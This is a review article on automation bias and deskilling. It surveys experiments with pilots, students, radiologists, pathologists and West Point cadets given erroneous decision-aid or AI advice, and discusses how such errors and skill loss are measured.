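# Automation bias and skill loss in people who rely on AI decision aids: the experiments and what they show

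## What automation bias and skill loss are, and how they are measured

Automation bias is the tendency to use automated advice instead of checking for oneself, so that errors in the advice pass into the decision. The term comes from aviation research, where the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka introduced it and tested students and pilots in flight simulators with an unreliable aid. Doctors, soldiers, programmers and chatbot users now work with automated advice too. A second worry is that people who rely on a machine for long enough do worse when it is gone. This is usually called deskilling, though the word covers several quite different things. Some philosophers have extended it to ethics as moral deskilling, the hypothesised loss of the ability to notice, weigh and act on moral considerations through lack of practice.

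A decision aid is a system that detects, classifies or recommends while a person remains responsible for the decision. A spelling checker, for example, flags some words and suggests replacements, and the writer decides whether to accept them. If it suggests "Houseman" for the poet Housman and the writer accepts, although the correct name is on the cover of the book beside her, she makes a commission error, which means acting on wrong automated advice when other available information contradicts it. She can also make an omission error, which means missing a problem because the aid did not flag it. This happens if she types "causal" for "casual" and overlooks the mistake because the checker, which recognizes both as English words, does not underline it.

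Complacency is checking a usually reliable automated system less often than its real error rate warrants. A writer who rereads only her important letters is not complacent if her automated checker misses almost nothing, because rereading the rest would not be worth her time. The opposite failing is algorithm aversion, which is giving automated advice less weight than its accuracy deserves. The writer shows it if she switches the checker off after one silly suggestion and then sends out more mistakes than before.

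Researchers use these terms more loosely than the definitions suggest. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* quotes a medical definition that counts both commission and omission errors as automation bias. *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, by Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, links wrong advice to automation bias and missing advice to complacency. In their 2010 review of the experiments, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey noted that researchers had typically treated complacency and automation bias separately. They found complacency when people had several tasks at once and the manual ones competed with the automated one for attention. Complacency concerns how a person checks, so it can be present even when nothing goes wrong, and an experimenter who counts only errors will miss it.

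### From the control room to the decision aid

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, described the problem in 1983, before most of the current terms for it were in use. Her paper *Ironies of Automation* is about industrial process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. It describes a designer who regards the human operator as unreliable and tries to eliminate him from the system. The designer automates whatever he can work out how to automate and leaves the rest to the operator. The operator then has two jobs, watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails, and Bainbridge argued that automation makes him worse at both.

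An experienced operator can move a plant's output to a new level smoothly, with few adjustments, while a beginner overcorrects and makes the output swing around the target. Physical skills deteriorate when people do not use them, so Bainbridge argued that an experienced operator who has spent his time monitoring may perform like a beginner when he has to take over. He has to take over mainly when something has gone wrong and the job calls for more skill than usual. Bainbridge made a similar argument about knowledge. People readily retrieve what they use often, and they build up a working knowledge of a plant only by acting on it and seeing what happens. The operators who monitored plants in her day had once run them by hand. She reported a concern that the automated systems depended on those old skills, which later generations of operators could not be expected to have.

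Monitoring an automated system is also difficult. Vigilance studies had found that when very little happens, even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention on a source for more than about half an hour. Operators also stop monitoring a system effectively once it has run acceptably for a long time. Keeping a log does not help much, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. If management installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator has no clear standard for judging whether those decisions are wrong, and Bainbridge called this an impossible task. Her remedies included a short period of hands-on control in each shift or, failing that, practice on a simulator. She suspected that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, might need the greatest investment in training.

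*Ironies of Automation* is a five-page argument, and nobody should cite it as a measurement. The studies it draws on compare beginners with experts, so they don't show anyone losing a skill. The paper proposed mechanisms worth testing, and these have lasted. *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?* (Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues, 2012) used case studies from three domains to see where those mechanisms persisted.

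Parasuraman and Riley supplied much of the vocabulary in a 1997 paper that divided how people deal with automation into use, misuse, disuse and abuse. Use is the operator's choice to turn automation on or off. Misuse is overreliance, which can lead to poor monitoring or biased decisions, so it covers most of what later writers call automation bias and complacency. Disuse is neglect of automation, which they commonly traced to false alarms. If a designer sets an alarm to catch every fault without considering how rare the fault is, most of its alarms will be false. Suppose one case in 1,000 has the fault, and the alarm catches it but also sounds in 1% of the healthy cases. About eleven alarms will sound, and only one will be for a real fault. An operator who stops reacting to each alarm has correctly noticed that most of them are false.

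Disuse is not quite the same as algorithm aversion, because people can have good reason to discount an aid's advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes a commercial model for predicting sepsis that ran in hundreds of American hospitals before anyone evaluated it independently. When researchers did, they found that about 88% of its alerts were false and that it had missed two thirds of the sepsis episodes. A doctor who gives those alerts little weight is justified in doing so.

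Abuse, the last of the four, occurs when designers and managers automate functions without due regard for the consequences for human performance. The operator's role becomes a by-product of their decisions, which is also Bainbridge's complaint about leftover tasks. Both papers attribute part of the problem to the degree of automation and to how designers decide it. The degree of automation is how much of the work the machine does, from gathering information to choosing and carrying out an action.

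### Four outcomes under one word

Bainbridge used "deskilled" mainly to describe a job that automation had reduced to monitoring. Applied to a person, the word can mean at least four things, and the example of the writer with the spelling checker can illustrate all of them.

A writer who uses a spell checker may accept a wrong correction to "Housman" even though she would have spelled the name correctly on a typewriter. She may also have suffered skill decay, a fall in an ability caused by lack of practice, if she could spell "accommodate" at twenty but no longer can at fifty. Her daughter, who has always written with the checker, may never have learned the word. This is failed skill formation, in which a person doesn't acquire an ability because the aid does the work through which people learn it. Finally, the writer may make less effort, typing "accommodate" carelessly although she can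 spell it, because she expects the checker to underline any mistake.

These call for different remedies. A refresher course can restore a decayed skill, but not one the daughter never learned. Reduced effort may be sensible, and it becomes a problem only when the aid errs or the habit continues after the aid is gone. It also means less practice, which may in time cause skills to decay. That link is a hypothesis, though, and evidence for one outcome is not evidence for the next. A radiologist who follows a bad suggestion has not necessarily forgotten how to read a mammogram. Sánchez rightly treats following bad advice and losing unaided skill as separate harms with separate evidence.

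### Measuring the acceptance of wrong advice

A wrong-advice trial tests whether people accept incorrect advice by having them judge cases with an aid whose errors the experimenter already knows. Sánchez describes one by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the system some credibility. Of the next forty, twelve were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the very experienced.

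A test of omission errors needs cases in which the aid fails to give a warning that it should have given. In another experiment that Sánchez reviews, ten British breast-screening readers assessed 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. For the cancers that the AI had missed, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) was 71% unaided and 39% with the AI. The sample is small, and the researchers had deliberately enriched the set with cancers that the AI had missed.

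Accurate aids make automation bias hard to study because they rarely err. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues trained a classifier to judge whether a car's price was above or below $15,000. It reached 98% accuracy, so they had to alter some of its input to produce enough clear mistakes. Trials therefore tend to contain far more errors than a working system would make. They can show that people follow wrong advice and which conditions make this more common, but they are a poor guide to how often it happens in ordinary work. It is also uncertain whether automation itself causes the harm. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same incorrect advice reduced physicians' accuracy to a similar extent whether it was attributed to an AI system or a human expert.

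The sharpest measure follows single judgements. The participant judges a case alone, sees the advice, and judges again. A negative consultation is a case in which a person first judges correctly and then switches to the aid's wrong answer. A positive consultation, as Matschak and colleagues define it, runs the other way: the first judgement is wrong and correct advice puts it right. The negative consultation rate is then

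*initially correct judgements switched to the aid's wrong answer ÷ all initially correct judgements that met wrong advice.*

An invented example shows what we can and cannot learn from the rate. An operator judges 100 cases on her own and gets 80 right. The aid gets 90 right. She first judged 8 of the aid's 10 errors correctly, but she switches to the aid's wrong answer in 4 of them. The aid is also wrong in 2 of the 20 cases she got wrong. It could correct her in the other 18, and she accepts the correction in 12. She keeps her answer whenever the aid agrees with it.

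| Her first judgement | The aid | Cases | She switches | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 72 | 0 | 72 |
| Right | Wrong | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Wrong | Right | 18 | 12 | 12 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| All | | 100 | 16 | 88 |

Her negative consultation rate is 50%, because she gave up 4 of the 8 correct judgements that the aid contradicted. That is a lot of automation bias. Yet her final accuracy is 88%, compared with 80% without the aid, because she loses 4 cases by following the aid and gains 12. The aid could mislead her in only 8 cases, but it could help her in 18.

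She still does worse than the aid would have done alone, because she rejects too much good advice. Compared with copying every answer, she gains 4 cases by rejecting bad advice and loses 6 by rejecting good advice, so she gets 88 right instead of 90. An operator who copied every answer would have a negative consultation rate of 100% and be right 90% of the time, while one who ignored the aid would have a rate of zero and be right 80% of the time. A low rate by itself is therefore little evidence that an operator uses the aid well. Ideally, an operator would switch when the advice is right and keep her own answer when it is wrong. Matschak and colleagues call this calibrated reliance, and here it would give an accuracy of 98%. The operator in the table achieves it only to a small degree, switching in two thirds of the cases where she should and in half of those where she should not.

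Published rates often use a different denominator, which makes a large difference to the result. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and two weeks later with an AI. They divided the 38 negative consultations by all 560 aided judgements and reported a rate of about 7%. The same method would give the invented operator a rate of 4% instead of 50%. A rate calculated this way shows a hospital how often to expect this kind of error, but it doesn't measure how well a person holds on to a correct judgement. It also falls when engineers improve the aid, even if the people using it are just as suggestible as before.

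Judging tumour cells by eye is hard, and experts vary. No group of pathologists repeated the estimates after two weeks without the AI, so some of those 38 switches may be cases in which a pathologist would have changed his estimate anyway.

### Measuring what is left when the aid is gone

The basic way to measure skill loss is the removal test, which tests people's unaided performance after a period of working with an aid. The interpretation depends on what the result is compared with. Comparing it with the same people's performance while they had the aid doesn't measure skill loss, because removing the aid can lower performance by itself. The operator in the table drops from 88 to 80 when the aid is removed, even though she has lost no skill.

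A better comparison is with her own unaided score before she began to use it. For skill decay such a before-and-after measurement of the same people is close to indispensable, since nobody can lose an ability she never had. But it is not enough. Suppose that she scored 80 unaided in January, worked with the aid until July, and then scored 74 without it. Perhaps she has become rusty. Perhaps the July cases were harder, or the department was short of staff, or she was tired of tests. The way to find out is to look at similar people who worked from January to July with no aid. If they also went from 80 to 74, the aid made no difference. If they fell to 70, the people with the aid held up better than they would have done without it. And if the others improved to 84, because six months of unaided practice taught them something, then the aid cost her ten points and not six:

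*(74 − 80) − (84 − 80) = −10.*

Part of that ten is skill she lost, and the rest is improvement she never made. A flat score can therefore hide a loss if everybody else improved in the meantime. Sánchez grades before-and-after findings without such a group as a "signal", useful for generating hypotheses, because changes over time or in the mix of cases could explain them. Researchers should also assign the aid at random, because people who choose to use it may be those who were already losing interest in the work.

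Beginners have no earlier skill to measure, so studies of them rely on a comparison group. Some people learn with the aid, others learn without it, and both groups then take the same test unaided. If the groups started at the same level, a lower score among those who learned with the aid is evidence that they failed to develop the skill, rather than that they lost it.

Reduced effort is the hardest of the four to isolate, because on the day of the test it looks just like a missing skill. A person who has been given answers for an hour and suddenly has to work without them may be annoyed, out of rhythm or unwilling to start. Bainbridge described another temporary handicap, in which an operator has to take over without knowing what the process has been doing. Manual operators would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for this. Someone who must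 take over at once has no time to do so, and may perform badly for twenty minutes before performing well.

Experimenters can help distinguish missing skill from low effort by testing everybody again, still unaided, some days or weeks later. If a drop in performance has disappeared by then, it probably came from low effort or from adjusting to work without the aid. If a gap between the groups remains, missing skill is a more likely explanation. This inference is uncertain because the first test gives people a little practice, and a rusty skill may come back quickly with use. Experimenters can also record how long people spend on each problem and how many they skip, or pay them for correct answers. If a small payment closes the gap, the group that did worse already had the skill.

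## Students and pilots in flight simulators with an unreliable aid

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people who flew a simulated flight alone with people who had a computer watching the instruments alongside them. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, describes what appears to be the same experiment in more detail. Eighty undergraduates each sat in front of a screen divided into quarters. In one quarter, they used a joystick to keep a moving target lined up with a symbol for their own aircraft. This task never stopped and took most of their attention. In another, they followed the aircraft across a map and pressed a button whenever it passed a red or blue triangle. A third quarter showed gauges. If one gauge went into its red zone, the student pressed the button for that gauge, and if three did so at once, the student pressed a reset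 button.

For half of the students, the last quarter of the screen showed messages from an automated monitoring aid, which announced events and recommended which button to press. The other half had no aid. After two five-minute practice runs, everyone flew eight trials of a little over eight minutes each, with 100 events in all. The aid failed to announce six of these events and gave a wrong instruction for another six. The experimenters warned the students that the aid was not completely reliable but that the gauges and the map were always right. Everyone in the aided group remembered afterwards that the gauges and the map were always right. A student could therefore catch any of the twelve failures by looking at another part of the screen.

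Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), while those without it missed 0.18 of them (3%). Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) gives the same omission rates for the published paper. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, a commission rate of 65%, and almost a quarter of them followed all six.

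According to the abstract of the 1999 paper, students without the aid outperformed those who had it. This is true of the events on which the aid failed, but the averages in Skitka's report show that students with the aid did better over all 100 events. The figures below for the twelve failures follow from those averages by subtraction.

| The aid's performance | Events | Right with the aid | Right without it |
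|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 88 | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| No announcement | 6 | 3.56 | 5.82 |
| Wrong instruction | 6 | 2.08 | about 6 |
| All | 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The unaided students' full marks for the wrong instructions mean little, because they never received those instructions. Their score on the unannounced events is also too high, because any button press counted as noticing the event, even if it was the wrong button. The aid's overall advantage of five points is therefore probably an underestimate.

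With the aid, students gave about eleven more correct responses on the ordinary events and about six fewer on the events where it failed. If they had behaved the same way with a less reliable aid, it would have started to do more harm than good when it failed on about one event in five. But they might have behaved differently, since people may watch a bad aid more closely than a good one.

### Professional pilots and a false fire warning

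Pilots, who have far more training than students with ten minutes of practice, also acted on a false warning. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), in *Automation Bias*, tested pilots who flew "glass-cockpit" aircraft, in which computer screens replace most of the old dials. Aviation Today describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco, with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. The central warning display announced an engine fire that did not exist. The pilots had heard during their preparation that they could check five other indicators of a fire. Virtually all of them shut the engine down.

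On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots answered that the warning message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. So they knew what to do but didn't do it in the simulator. The student and pilot experiments both measure errors people make while they have an aid, so neither can show that anyone lost a skill.

Mosier and colleagues also found that pilots, when explaining their decisions, were likely to "remember" signs that had never appeared but would be expected if the problem were real. A pilot who sincerely recalls a second sign of fire will believe that she checked the warning before acting on it, so she has no reason to be more careful next time. An investigator who relies on her account will conclude that the other instruments also indicated a fire.

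We can't tell from the fire warning trial how often pilots would have shut down a healthy engine without the computer, since without it there would have been no warning. Aviation Today cites a separate study with a comparison, in which 75% of the crews with auto-sensing equipment shut down an engine, against 25% of the pilots with paper checklists. That 50-point difference is a better estimate of what automation adds than the near-unanimous response to the fire warning.

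### Attention or a mental shortcut

One explanation for why people follow an instruction they could disprove at a glance grew out of earlier work on complacency. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) gave people three tasks at once in a simulated cockpit. Participants tracked a target and managed the fuel by hand, while an automatic routine monitored the engine gauges. The routine missed some malfunctions, which the participants had to catch themselves. The share of malfunctions it caught stayed constant for some participants and changed over time for others.

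People whose routine had constant reliability detected substantially fewer of its failures. The difference emerged after about twenty minutes. But when the experimenters took away the tracking and the fuel and left only the gauges, people caught the failures efficiently, whether or not the reliability varied. They were evidently able to monitor the routine. With other work to do, and with a routine that behaved the same way all the time, they stopped doing it well. (Handing the task back to the operator at intervals is one remedy that researchers have tried.)

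In their 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey extended this explanation from complacency to automation bias. An operator with several tasks has limited attention, so she shifts it from what the aid covers to what she has to do by hand. Usually nothing goes wrong, so nothing prompts her to correct the habit. She then misses problems that the aid misses and follows its wrong instructions because she isn't looking at the gauge. Even if she does glance at it, she may not take in what it shows.

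The competing account treats automation bias as a mental shortcut. Mosier and colleagues defined it as the errors that result from using automated cues as a "heuristic replacement" for careful information seeking. A heuristic is a rule of thumb, here something like "the computer is usually right, so do what it recommends". Skitka told Aviation Today that people like to take shortcuts. The article also lists related tendencies, such as making less effort on a shared job and deferring to whoever appears to be the authority.

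If divided attention causes the errors, they should increase as the manual tasks become more demanding and largely disappear when there are none, as happened in 1993. If people use a shortcut, an operator with nothing else to do might still follow the computer to avoid the effort of thinking. On a strong version of the shortcut account, she would follow it even with a contradictory dial reading in front of her, because she gives the computer's message more weight.

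Skitka tested this strong version with written scenarios. She asked 70 students to imagine that they were flying a plane with two engines. The computer reported that the first engine was on fire, while the gauges showed that the first was normal and the second was failing. The students learned how reliable each source was, such as 50% for the computer and 80% for the gauges, and decided which engine to turn off. Each student made eighteen such choices with different reliability figures. Skitka scored a choice as +1 if it followed the computer and −1 if it followed the gauges, and the average was 0.01. Most students followed the more reliable source. Similar scenarios about a car and a nuclear reactor gave averages of −0.01 and 0.04.

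Skitka concluded that people in the simulator act before looking at the gauges, rather than looking at them and discounting what they show. This fits her results, but the written scenario demanded little of the students. They had no target to track, and the page told them what the gauges showed and how far to trust them. We can infer that people have no general preference for computers over gauges, but it is harder to infer that a busy pilot never sees a normal reading and dismisses it.

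Students in the reactor scenario also showed a bias towards action. They tended to follow whichever source recommended an emergency shutdown, and about equally so, with an average of 0.36 when it was the computer and −0.38 when it was the gauges. In the flight simulator, the aid's instructions always called for some action, while the gauges usually called for none or for a different one. Part of the 65% commission rate, and of the response to the fire warning, may therefore come from a preference for action, which a colleague's shout could have triggered just as well.

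The attentional account explains omission errors better, because nothing happens at the crucial moment to prompt a decision. It has some trouble with another result from the 1999 experiment. If the aided students had moved their attention from the gauges to the joystick, we'd expect them to track the target better than the unaided students, but they did not do significantly better. They also didn't report making less effort.

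With commission errors, the message draws attention to the event, and the operator must then decide whether to take another second to check the gauge. A rule of thumb could easily settle that. But "don't bother looking" is a rule about where to direct attention, so here the two accounts nearly describe the same thing. Parasuraman and Manzey accepted something like this, holding that automation bias depends on attention as well as on how people make decisions.

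### What makes the errors more or less common

Skitka's second experiment tested ways to get people to check the aid. It used the same simulator with 144 students, some working alone and some in pairs. One group heard that they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges, and another that they must. A third group also learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Out of six wrong instructions, the first group followed 3.84 on average, the second 3.31 and the third 2.59. Only the explanation of the errors made a reliable difference. Adding the word "Verify" to every message had no effect.

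Even with the best instruction, students followed 43% of the wrong advice, and the instruction didn't reduce omission errors. This may be because a message from the aid can remind people of their training, and in an omission error there is no message. Parasuraman and Manzey wrote that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, which is right if "prevent" means eliminate.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) reported that teams of two were as likely as individuals to make both kinds of error. But the co-pilots in this experiment had 75 multiplication problems to work on while they were supposed to be monitoring, so a colleague whose only job was to check the aid might do much better.

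Mosier and colleagues found that making pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. But some pilots reported feeling accountable anyway, and they were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to make errors. An airline can't do much with this finding, because the researchers discovered it after the fact and did not create the feeling. Conscientious pilots may both feel accountable and check their instruments, and telling other pilots that they are responsible will not make them conscientious.

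Time pressure seems to worsen performance, but it is less clear that it worsens automation bias. *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025) summarises work by Rieger and Manzey (2022), in which people inspected X-ray images of luggage, with or without a decision aid, and had either 4.5 or 9 seconds per image. Participants agreed with many of the aid's wrong recommendations. However, time pressure affected performance whether or not they had the aid, so at least some of the harm comes from having too little time to inspect each image.

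In the other experiment, Tatasciore and Loft (2024) had participants assign unmanned vehicles to missions by accepting or rejecting automated advice. Participants detected fewer of the aid's errors when they had 12 seconds to decide than when they had 25. According to Salatino and colleagues' summary, everyone had the advice, so we can't tell how much worse people would have become at choosing a vehicle by themselves.

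The kind of error an aid makes matters too. An engineer can reduce false alarms by requiring stronger evidence before the alarm sounds, but the aid will then miss more real problems. Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026), in *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*, studied both kinds of error in a simulated drone task. Their 68 participants used a collision-avoidance aid that was prone either to misses or to false alarms. The experimenters measured compliance (acting when the aid gives an alarm) and reliance (taking no action when it gives none). Earlier studies had found that false alarms and misses affect compliance and reliance differently, but a false alarm is usually much easier to notice than a miss, so Jackson and colleagues made both equally noticeable.

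Misses and false alarms reduced trust by a similar amount, but they affected behaviour differently. People complied more with alarms from the aid that was prone to misses, and relied more on the silence of the aid that was prone to false alarms. This makes sense, because when an aid often misses collisions but rarely raises a false alarm, it is reasonable to take its alarms seriously but not to assume that silence means safety. Asking people only how much they trusted the aid would not have revealed this difference.

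### Is it a mistake to rely on an aid that is usually right?

An aid is meant to save its user some checking, so a few errors that get through don't prove complacency. Alberdi and colleagues (2009) objected to the term "over-reliance", arguing that it may reflect a misunderstanding of why people make these errors and may lead organisations to choose remedies that don't work.

To show that someone relies too much on an aid, we need to know how much checking would have been best. A check is worth making if

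*p × d × L > c,*

where *p* is the chance that the aid is wrong, *d* the chance that checking will reveal this, *L* the loss from acting on the error and *c* the cost of the check. The last of these includes whatever the operator neglects while she is looking.

In the 1999 experiment, six of the aid's 94 instructions were wrong, so *p* was about 6%. The gauges and the map were always accurate, so we can set *d* at 1 for a student who reads them properly. If we count the loss from following a wrong instruction as one correct response, a student should check every instruction unless checking loses her more than one correct response for every sixteen checks. She could check by looking at another part of the same screen, which is unlikely to have lost her that many.

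The students can't plead that they overestimated the aid either. Its instructions were right 94% of the time by Skitka's reckoning, and the students' average guess was about 82%. If they believed this while they were flying, a check should have seemed nearly three times as valuable to them as it really was. (They gave the estimate afterwards, when the errors they had noticed may have been fresh in their minds.)

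Omission errors are easier to excuse, because a student could reasonably decide not to keep checking the gauges. A gauge stayed red for ten seconds if nobody pressed the button, so to be certain of catching every unannounced gauge event, a student had to look at least once every ten seconds, or about 400 times over the eight trials. Only four of the six unannounced events were on the gauges, and the other two were on the map. That works out to about 100 looks for each gauge event, compared with about 16 checks for each wrong instruction.

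The students without the aid, however, had to watch the gauges constantly, and they missed almost nothing. Their tracking was not significantly worse. Constant watching therefore seems to have interfered little with tracking, and the students with the aid could probably have watched the gauges more without tracking much worse. If they had kept their advantage on the ordinary events and matched the unaided students on the twelve failures, they would have got about 95 events right. Instead they got 89, almost the same as the 88 they would have got by copying the aid every time.

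We can't calculate exactly how much the students should have checked, because the experiment didn't specify how to weigh missed gauges against poor tracking. If keeping the target aligned mattered enough, a student might be right never to look away from it. But then she would also have to ignore the aid's messages, and these students read them and did what they recommended. I think the commission errors are good evidence that students checked too little, and the omission errors are weaker evidence.

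The 1993 experiment is weaker still on this point. People detected the routine's failures when they had nothing else to do, so checking took no time away from other tasks. They also detected more failures when the routine's reliability varied, which made past success a poor guide to the next failure. A perfectly rational operator would do the same. The people with the constant routine may well have checked too seldom, but the experiment did not specify how much the other two tasks mattered, so "complacency" is a stronger word than the result supports. The time-pressure experiments have the same limitation, because a three-second check uses most of the time available when a person has only 4.5 seconds.

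The pilots who shut down the engine have a better excuse than the students. Fire warnings on real aircraft are seldom false, and an unnecessary shutdown is usually less dangerous than a fire that nobody puts out, so a habit of obeying the warning might serve a pilot well for a whole career and fail only in a simulator experiment. But the pilots themselves answered that the message alone did not justify a shutdown. They therefore fell short of their own standard, whatever the optimal response was, unless they adopted that standard only after they began to suspect that the fire had been false.

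To measure directly how far participants depart from the optimal rate of looking at the gauges, an experimenter would have to pay them a fixed amount for each failure they caught and each second on target. She could then calculate the optimal rate from these amounts and measure the actual rate with an eye tracker.

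## Cadets, pathologists and the public given wrong AI advice

Virtually all the pilots in the fire-warning trial shut down a healthy engine, so expertise doesn't always stop people from following wrong advice. It might still make them less likely to follow it, but the early simulator experiments can't show whether it does, because the students and the pilots did different tasks. A better test gives people with different levels of knowledge the same task and aid.

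### Members of the public identifying aircraft

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or to an enemy's. Participants learned which features to look for and did five practice rounds with feedback and no time limit. In the next ten rounds, they had seven or ten seconds to look at an aircraft with some of its features partly or wholly hidden.

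After most of their first answers, participants received a recommendation and could keep their answer or switch. The recommendation came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, described as either extensively tested and trained or still in training. The experimenters made the advice right or wrong at random, regardless of the description.

Participants switched in 23% of the rounds in which they had advice. Horowitz and Kahn predicted that people who knew nothing about AI would distrust it, people who knew a little would trust it too much, and people who knew a lot would rely on it about as much as they should. This would be in line with the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know. To test the prediction, they built an index of AI knowledge from a short quiz and questions about how much participants had heard about and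 used AI. In their statistical model, the chance of switching after AI advice rose from 20% at the bottom of the index to 25%, then fell to 16% at the top.

The fall is less solid than it looks. The published coefficients give 16% for an index score of 1, but the highest score in the sample was 0.86, for which they give about 19%. They put the peak at a score of about 0.42, while three quarters of the participants scored below about 0.31. For most people in the sample, then, the model implies that knowing more about AI went with more switching. (The raw averages peak earlier, near the average score of 0.23.)

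Switching also includes giving up a wrong answer for a right one, so the 16% rate doesn't measure automation bias and could be too high, too low or about right. Horowitz and Kahn separated good switches from bad ones in one analysis. Among participants who had done poorly during practice, the share of good switches rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as their AI background increased. Indiscriminate switching would produce roughly 50%, since the advice was right half the time and these participants' own answers were probably not much better than guesses. So knowledge of AI may help weak performers tell good advice from bad, although few people in the sample knew much about AI.

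The average participant got only 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, when guessing would give 2.5. People who can barely tell the two kinds of aircraft apart have little reason to prefer their own answers to anyone else's. It therefore seems sensible that participants who got no practice rounds right switched their answers after AI advice over 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those who got every round right.

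### West Point cadets

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger. The cadets only had to identify an aircraft, whereas participants in the Israeli targeting experiments discussed later had to decide on an attack.

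In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture, the public followed wrong AI advice 9.0% of the time and the cadets 3.9%. Algorithm aversion, which Kahn and colleagues measured as failing to switch when the advice was right, was about 45% in both groups.

The public's percentages are out of 1,592 rounds and the cadets' out of 516, about what we would expect if the researchers counted every easier round with AI advice, including those in which the advice agreed with the first answer. If they did, "aversion" includes people who were right from the start and had no reason to switch. That would inflate the cadets' aversion figure more than the public's, because the cadets got 77% of their practice rounds right, compared with 52% for the public.

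We can make a rough correction by assuming that first answers were as accurate as in practice and that the advice was wrong half the time.

| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 1,592 | 516 |
| Switched to wrong advice | 143 | 20 |
| Did not switch after right advice | 718 | 229 |
| Right first answers lost to wrong advice (estimate) | 35% | 10% |
| Wrong first answers corrected by right advice (estimate) | 20% | 49% |

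The fourth row estimates the negative consultation rate. On these estimates, the cadets were better at both rejecting bad advice and accepting good advice, a stronger result than the paper claims. The exact figures are uncertain because first answers were probably less accurate under time pressure than in practice. But if only 65% of the cadets' first answers were right, the cadets would still have accepted about a third of the good corrections.

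Kahn and colleagues describe the cadets as better calibrated, partly because they followed less wrong advice. The cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested as when it was described as still in training (8.5% against 4.6%), while the description made almost no difference to the public. They were more enthusiastic about AI's benefits but less inclined to believe that it is more accurate than people. It is reasonable to consider how well an aid has been tested, but doing so did not help the cadets here because both advisers were wrong equally often.

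The paper suggests that military education and exposure to AI may explain the difference. The cadets knew more about AI, but in a regression on the rounds with wrong advice, AI background did not predict who followed it, and neither did practice scores, age or sex. Being a cadet still predicted it after adjustment for all of these, with a predicted rate of following wrong advice of 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public. The difference therefore doesn't seem to be due to what the AI questions measured.

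The cadets may simply have been better at identifying aircraft. Five practice rounds are a crude measure of ability, so adjusting for them removes only part of its influence. The academy also selects its students, and the participants had volunteered for a little course credit. The public sample came from nine countries and answered in 2022, three years before the cadets. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove training made the difference. That would require testing cadets before and after the training, along with similar students who did not receive it.

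### Pathologists and a 25% threshold

Cadets are quick learners on this task, not experts. In the tumour-cell experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, nearly all the participants were qualified pathologists, most with more than fifteen years of experience, and the task was part of their ordinary work. They looked at twenty images, half of them with a ten-second countdown. The AI was a working system, and the researchers had not planted its errors. It was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

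One common kind of DNA test requires at least 25% tumour cells, so the researchers counted an estimate as correct if it was on the right side of that threshold. In 67 of the 560 aided judgements, an expert switched from their first answer to the AI's side of the threshold. The switch was right in 29 cases and wrong in the other 38, which are the negative consultations mentioned earlier.

Yet the AI also made the estimates more accurate on average. Without time pressure, the average error fell from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7, and with time pressure from 15.3 to 12.2. An estimate can move closer to the truth and still end up on the wrong side of the threshold. If the true figure is 24% and a pathologist changes his estimate from 5% to 27%, his error falls from 19 points to 3, but he now sends the laboratory a sample that it should not test.

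Negative consultations were equally frequent with and without the countdown, at 19 in each condition, but the countdown seemed to make them worse. Their average error was 28 points with the countdown and 19 without it, though two groups of 19 are too small to establish much.

Rosbach and colleagues also looked for anchoring, the tendency of a number that people have seen to pull their own estimates towards it. They modelled each final estimate as a mixture of the expert's first estimate and the AI's prediction:

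*final estimate ≈ 0.55 × own first estimate + 0.44 × AI prediction.*

If a pathologist first estimates 20% and the AI gives 40%, his final estimate will be about 29%. Moving only partway toward the AI's figure is enough to take him across the threshold. With the countdown, the weight on the AI's estimate rose from 0.41 to 0.48, and the weight on the pathologist's own estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50.

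Weights this close to equal are not clear evidence of bias, because averaging two independent and similarly accurate estimates is usually better than relying on either. The paper cites work that treats a weight of about one half as rational. The experts still moved towards the AI when its prediction was worse than their own, but they often had no way of knowing that it was worse. The AI's weight may also overstate its influence, because a pathologist who corrects his own mistake on the second viewing will seem to have moved towards the AI when the AI is right.

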